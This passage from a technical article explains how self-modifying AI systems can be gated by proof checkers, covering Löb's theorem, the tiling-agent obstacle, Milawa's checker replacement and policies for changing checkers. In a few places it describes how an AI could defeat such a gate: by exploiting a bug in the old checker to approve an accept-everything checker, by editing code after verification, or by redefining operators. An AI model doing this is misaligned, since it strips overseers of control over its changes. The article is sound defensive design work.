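The search also takes a lot of computation. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries all programs that might produce a proof and gives shorter ones more time. If the right program has 20 instructions chosen from a set of 50, there are about 10³⁴ programs of that length, and the search may take roughly 10³⁴ times as long as running the right program. Schmidhuber points out that this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task, and that the machine can later replace its searcher with a better one, though the initial searcher would still have to find the first useful proof.

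A Gödel machine must ignore every change that it cannot prove to be an improvement. Schmidhuber argues that humans cannot do much either when no proof exists. But developers often adopt a change because it did well in tests, and accept that some will turn out badly.

### Löb's theorem

A system that reasons about its successor's proofs faces a further limit. Let T be a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let `Prov(P)` mean that the statement P has a proof from T. Anyone who trusts T believes that `Prov(P) implies P`. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway:

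`if T proves "Prov(P) implies P", then T proves P`

For example, let P be `0 = 1`. "If 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that T has no proof of 0 = 1, and so no contradictions. If T could prove this about itself, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Kurt Gödel's methods make it possible to construct L so that it is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P". Now assume that T proves `Prov(P) implies P`. T can then carry out the following argument:

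1. Suppose L has a proof. Then the equivalent statement, `Prov(L) implies P`, has one too.
2. If L has a proof, T can check that proof, so `Prov(L)` also has a proof. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of P. So `Prov(L)` implies `Prov(P)`.
3. By assumption, `Prov(P)` implies P. So `Prov(L)` implies P.
4. Step 3 is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
5. T can check this proof too, which establishes `Prov(L)`. By step 3, P follows.

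A version of the theorem also holds for reasoners with limited time and memory, so real computers don't escape it.

### Why a gate cannot approve its own copy

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) examine what this means for an AI that builds its own successors. They call agents *tiling* if they approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

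Suppose a gate accepts a change only if someone proves from T that the change is safe. The AI proposes a new gate that uses the same axioms and the same rule but runs faster. The obvious argument for the new gate is:

- The new gate accepts a change `c` only if T proves `safe(c)`.
- Whatever T proves is true.
- So every change that the new gate accepts is safe.

The second line requires `Prov(safe(c)) implies safe(c)` for every `c`. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular change only if it can prove that the change is safe. The new gate will have to check changes that nobody has written yet, and some of them will be unsafe. So T cannot prove the second line for all of them unless T contains a contradiction. The old gate therefore cannot approve the new one this way, even though both gates use the same axioms.

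This *Löbian obstacle* doesn't make the new gate unsafe, and it doesn't affect every successor. If the new gate used only a simple method, such as calculating ranges, T might well be strong enough to prove that method sound. Lean could prove Keel's 50 rules correct because Lean's logic covers much more than those rules do.

The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they have to handle self-referential statements. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of these logics.

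### Ways round the obstacle

The old system can use stronger axioms than its successor and prove the successor's axioms sound. But if every generation does this, each one is weaker than the last, and the system eventually has too few axioms left. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless series of agents that never falls below a chosen strength. In such a series, the work may never get done if every agent can justify leaving it to its successor.

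The same paper proposes letting the successor think but not act. The original agent then only has to trust the successor's judgement about particular actions, which is an easier problem. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean that some parts of its code are off limits, in which case the part that acts cannot improve.

Another possibility is to give up certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

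*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a system that estimates how likely a statement is to be true from the arguments for and against it. Such a system might count the mere existence of an argument as evidence, which would be a form of trust in its own reasoning. It might even conclude that the standard axioms of set theory are almost surely free of contradictions, although if they are, this cannot be proved from the axioms themselves. But a later argument could overturn the estimate, so a gate that had approved a new checker on this basis might have to withdraw its approval after the checker had already let changes through.

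*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two logics that avoid the obstacle. Any such logic has to drop or weaken at least one of the usual assumptions about knowledge or belief.

### How Milawa replaces its checker

Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, replaces its own checker with stronger ones without running into the limit set by Löb's theorem. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) explains how. The first 800 of the kernel's 1,700 lines of code define a checker that accepts only proofs that spell out every step in terms of the logic's basic rules.

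Proofs of this kind are very long, so Milawa's users work with *tactics*, programs that automatically simplify a statement or split it into cases. Davis wanted to prove the tactics correct, but those proofs became too large to be practical when every step was written out.

The kernel has a command called `switch`, which installs a new checker. It works only if the current checker has already accepted a proof of the *fidelity claim*:

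`for every x that the new checker accepts, there is a p that the first checker accepts, and x and p prove the same statement`

Milawa replaces its checker repeatedly, from Level 1 to Level 11. *Milawa*, the project's website, labels the checkers alphabetically, starting with A. A is short enough for people to verify by reading. A then verifies B, B verifies C, and so on.

The change from Level 1 to Level 2 adds many shortcuts, one of which turns "A or B" into "B or A". Level 1 has no rule for this, but two of its rules can do the job together. The first rule allows "not A or A" at any time. The second rule concludes "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". A Level 1 proof therefore needs these lines:

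1. `A or B` (already proved)
2. `not A or A` (first rule)
3. `B or A` (second rule, applied to lines 1 and 2 with A in place of C)

Level 2 allows the swap as a single step. To justify this, Davis wrote a function called a *builder*, which takes a proof of "A or B" and returns the complete Level 1 proof of "B or A". He then proved that the builder's result has the form of a proof, that its conclusion is "B or A", and that the first checker accepts the result whenever it accepts the proof of "A or B".

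Because every shortcut has a builder, someone could expand any Level 2 proof into a Level 1 proof, one step at a time. This establishes the fidelity claim, which requires only that the Level 1 proof exists, so nobody has to carry out the expansion. By Level 11, a single step can stand for a series of tactics.

The fidelity claim always refers to the first checker, even when Level 10 checks the proof for Level 11. This prevents small losses from building up over a series of changes, which can happen when a gate compares each version only with the previous one.

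### Provable instead of true

Milawa avoids Löb's obstacle because the fidelity claim is about provability, not truth:

| Statement | Can the old system prove it? |
|---|---|
| `Prov_new(P) implies P` | Not for every P, if the new system proves at least as much as the old one |
| `Prov_new(P) implies Prov_first(P)` | Yes, if it can describe how to expand each new proof |

The second statement compares two ways of writing proofs. If the first checker's axioms contained a contradiction, Level 11 would have the same contradiction but no additional ones. `switch` acts on any fidelity claim that the current checker has accepted, without requiring the kernel to prove that its axioms are true, so trust in those axioms has to come from people.

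Davis and Myreen strengthened the case for this trust by using HOL4, a separate theorem prover, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel follows it. They also verified Jitawa, the software that runs the kernel, down to its 8,200 lines of machine code, except for a 200-line C program that starts it. Together, these proofs show that Milawa never proves a false statement, no matter how anyone uses `switch`. Milawa's logic couldn't have proved its own soundness, by Löb's theorem. HOL4 can prove it because HOL4's logic is stronger, but HOL4 can't prove its own logic sound either.

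The fidelity claim is about the new checker's mathematical definition, but the kernel runs a program. Milawa keeps the two consistent by passing each definition to both the logic and the programming language, and by blocking attempts to redefine the kernel's functions. If an AI could edit the program after the proof, the proof would no longer apply to the checker that the kernel runs.

### Known rewrites and unknown proposals

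Some programs change their own code in ways that a verifier can analyse beforehand. Suppose the retry program sometimes overwrites the number 60 in its code with 30, and later changes it back. A verifier can treat this number as a variable with two possible values and prove that the delay stays between 0 and 59 in both cases. Jitawa goes further, with a compiler that writes new machine code while Milawa is running. The compiler does not change, so Davis and Myreen could prove in advance that the code it produces will be correct.

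An AI that proposes changes isn't a fixed program with predictable output, so a gate has to check each proposal when it arrives. Milawa's `switch` command combines this kind of check with a general proof. The HOL4 proof covers the command itself, for any checker that might be proposed, and the kernel requires a separate proof for each particular checker.

### Policies for changing the checker or the language

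A designer can choose among several policies, and can apply different ones to different parts of a gate.

| Policy | What the AI may change | What a change needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen checker and language | Programs only | The usual check | False rejections remain until people improve the checker |
| Growing library, fixed core | Functions and tactics too | Acceptance by the core | The core must check every basic step |
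| Conservativity proof | The checker too | A proof that the new checker accepts nothing the old one couldn't prove | The proofs are difficult, and a bug in the old checker can undermine them |
| Human approval | Anything | A person's decision | People are slow and can overlook faults |
| Editable language | The language the AI writes in | Depends on the designer | Existing text may change its meaning |

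Freezing the checker is the simplest policy, but people must still be able to repair it. A gate that had frozen Lean in June 2026 would still contain the soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed that summer. Freezing also requires knowing where the checker is. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys systems that include some that adapt their own harness while in use. If the checker is part of such a harness, the designers must move it out of the system's reach before freezing it.

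HOL4 and related provers have **a fixed core and a growing library**. They have a data type for theorems, and only the core's basic rules can create a value of this type. Anyone can add a tactic without proving it correct, because a faulty tactic may fail but cannot produce a false theorem. HOL Light, one of these provers, has a core of only about 400 lines. Similarly, an AI could add functions to SEVerA's library if Dafny verified each one against its contract.

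**A conservativity proof**, such as Milawa's fidelity claim, lets the AI replace the checker. The proof is easy if the new checker only adds tests, because the old checker then accepts everything the new one accepts. Many fixes for soundness bugs only add tests. But the old checker has to examine the proof, and if it has a bug, an AI that found the bug could use it to "prove" the fidelity of a checker that accepts everything. Repairing the old checker later wouldn't help, because the gate would no longer be using it. The gate should therefore have several independent checkers examine any proof about a new checker.

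Human approval is necessary when a change gives the AI more power. A proof cannot establish whether an agent should be allowed to make payments, for example. Antahkarana already requires human approval for looser policies. People are less suited to judging whether thousands of lines of a new checker are correct, and that judgment can rely more on a proof.

**An editable language** gives the AI the most freedom. In an *auto-syntactic model*, the agent can edit the programming language it writes in. The agent is part of that language, so changing the language also changes the agent. The designers could require a proof that every edit preserves certain safety properties.

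Some edits to a language are harmless. For example, an AI might add `clamp(x, 0, 59)` as a short form of `min(max(x, 0), 59)`. The gate can translate each program back into the old language and check the translation, so the checker stays the same. A new operation `send(address)`, which opens a network connection, can't be translated this way if the old language has no network access. Adding it would give programs a new permission, so a person should decide whether to allow it.

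An edit can also change the meaning of existing text. If the AI redefines `<=` to ignore minus signs, the specification `0 <= delay` holds for a delay of −8, even though its text is unchanged. The specification and the definitions it uses should therefore stay in the old language, which the AI cannot edit.

### What staying inside the old limits costs

A conservativity proof shows that a new checker accepts only what the old one could have justified. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) examines how such limits affect which tasks a system can solve. A system's *native reach* is the set of tasks that have an acceptable solution under its default permissions. Its *frontier* also includes tasks that have an acceptable solution under some other set of permissions that its existing rules allow. A task can belong to either set even if the AI can't find the solution.

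Lu compares a system with its successor under two conditions. For simplicity, assume that the only record of the AI's work is the finished program:

- **Authority:** if the successor's checker accepts a program as a solution to a task, the old checker would accept that task with the same program.
- **Exposure:** every program that the successor may submit by default is one that the old rules could have permitted.

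If both conditions hold, the successor's native reach lies inside the old frontier. For any task the successor can solve by default, there is a program that solves it and that the old rules could have permitted. The old checker would also have accepted the task with this program, so the task was already inside the old frontier. Lu calls the result elementary. In practice, it means that anyone who claims a successor can solve tasks beyond the old frontier has to show which condition the successor breaks.

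Lu illustrates this with a small program-repair task that doesn't involve a neural network. In the smallest version, a program has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and combines them in two stages:

`(v1 ? v2) ? (v3 ? v4)`

Each question mark stands for AND, OR or XOR, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. All three question marks start as AND. The old permissions let the AI change only the two inside the brackets, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 programs. The new permissions also let it change the one in the middle, which gives 27.

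One task is to compute `(v1 AND v2) OR (v3 AND v4)`. For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, the correct result is 1. Under the old permissions, the middle operation is always AND, so both brackets would have to give 1. But the second bracket combines two zeros, which gives 0 under AND, OR or XOR, so no program that the old permissions allow can solve this task.

Lu then measured how much an AI can improve without new permissions. One search method tried the programs in a fixed order. The other used the same order but remembered every input on which an earlier program had failed, and skipped programs that would fail on it too. Lu tested both on every solvable task, for programs with four and eight inputs:

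| Inputs | Permissions | Solvable tasks | Average checks without feedback | Average checks with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Old | 9 | 5.00 | 2.94 |
| 4 | New | 27 | 14.00 | 4.27 |
| 8 | Old | 81 | 41.00 | 5.56 |
| 8 | New | 2,187 | 1,094.00 | 10.42 |

With eight inputs and the new permissions, feedback reduced the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10, but it did not change which tasks could be solved. The saving in total computing time is smaller, because the method with feedback also has to work out which programs to skip. The new permissions made more tasks solvable but made the search longer.

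A new checker can also be more reliable without moving the frontier. Suppose a checker makes random errors but judges each submission correctly at least two-thirds of the time. If the gate runs it 101 times on the same submission and follows the majority, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most about 0.4% by Lu's formula. This bound holds only if the errors are independent, and a language model that judges the same program 101 times may repeat the same mistake.

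A gate that only checks for changes to the checker's code can miss an expansion in what the system accepts. Designers can move a test from the checker to the permission rules, or vice versa, without affecting which tasks the system can solve. Lu therefore compares what the whole system accepts instead of asking which component changed.

Under a gate that requires both conditions, the AI cannot natively solve tasks outside the old frontier until someone changes the rules. It can still become much faster and more reliable inside the frontier. Milawa's Level 11 checker proves no theorem that Level 1 couldn't prove in principle, but it made proofs practical that would otherwise have been too long. Sengupta notes a similar limit for statistical gates around a frozen language model, because the gates can only select among behaviours that the model already produces.

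How much the gate limits the AI depends on the language the designers start with. A format that can express only policy rules limits it heavily. If the AI may submit any Python program, the gate permits almost everything it could need to write, so the AI loses little, but the gate also rules out little. Harmful programs that the gate permits may be hard to find at first, and an AI that gets better at searching becomes more likely to find them.
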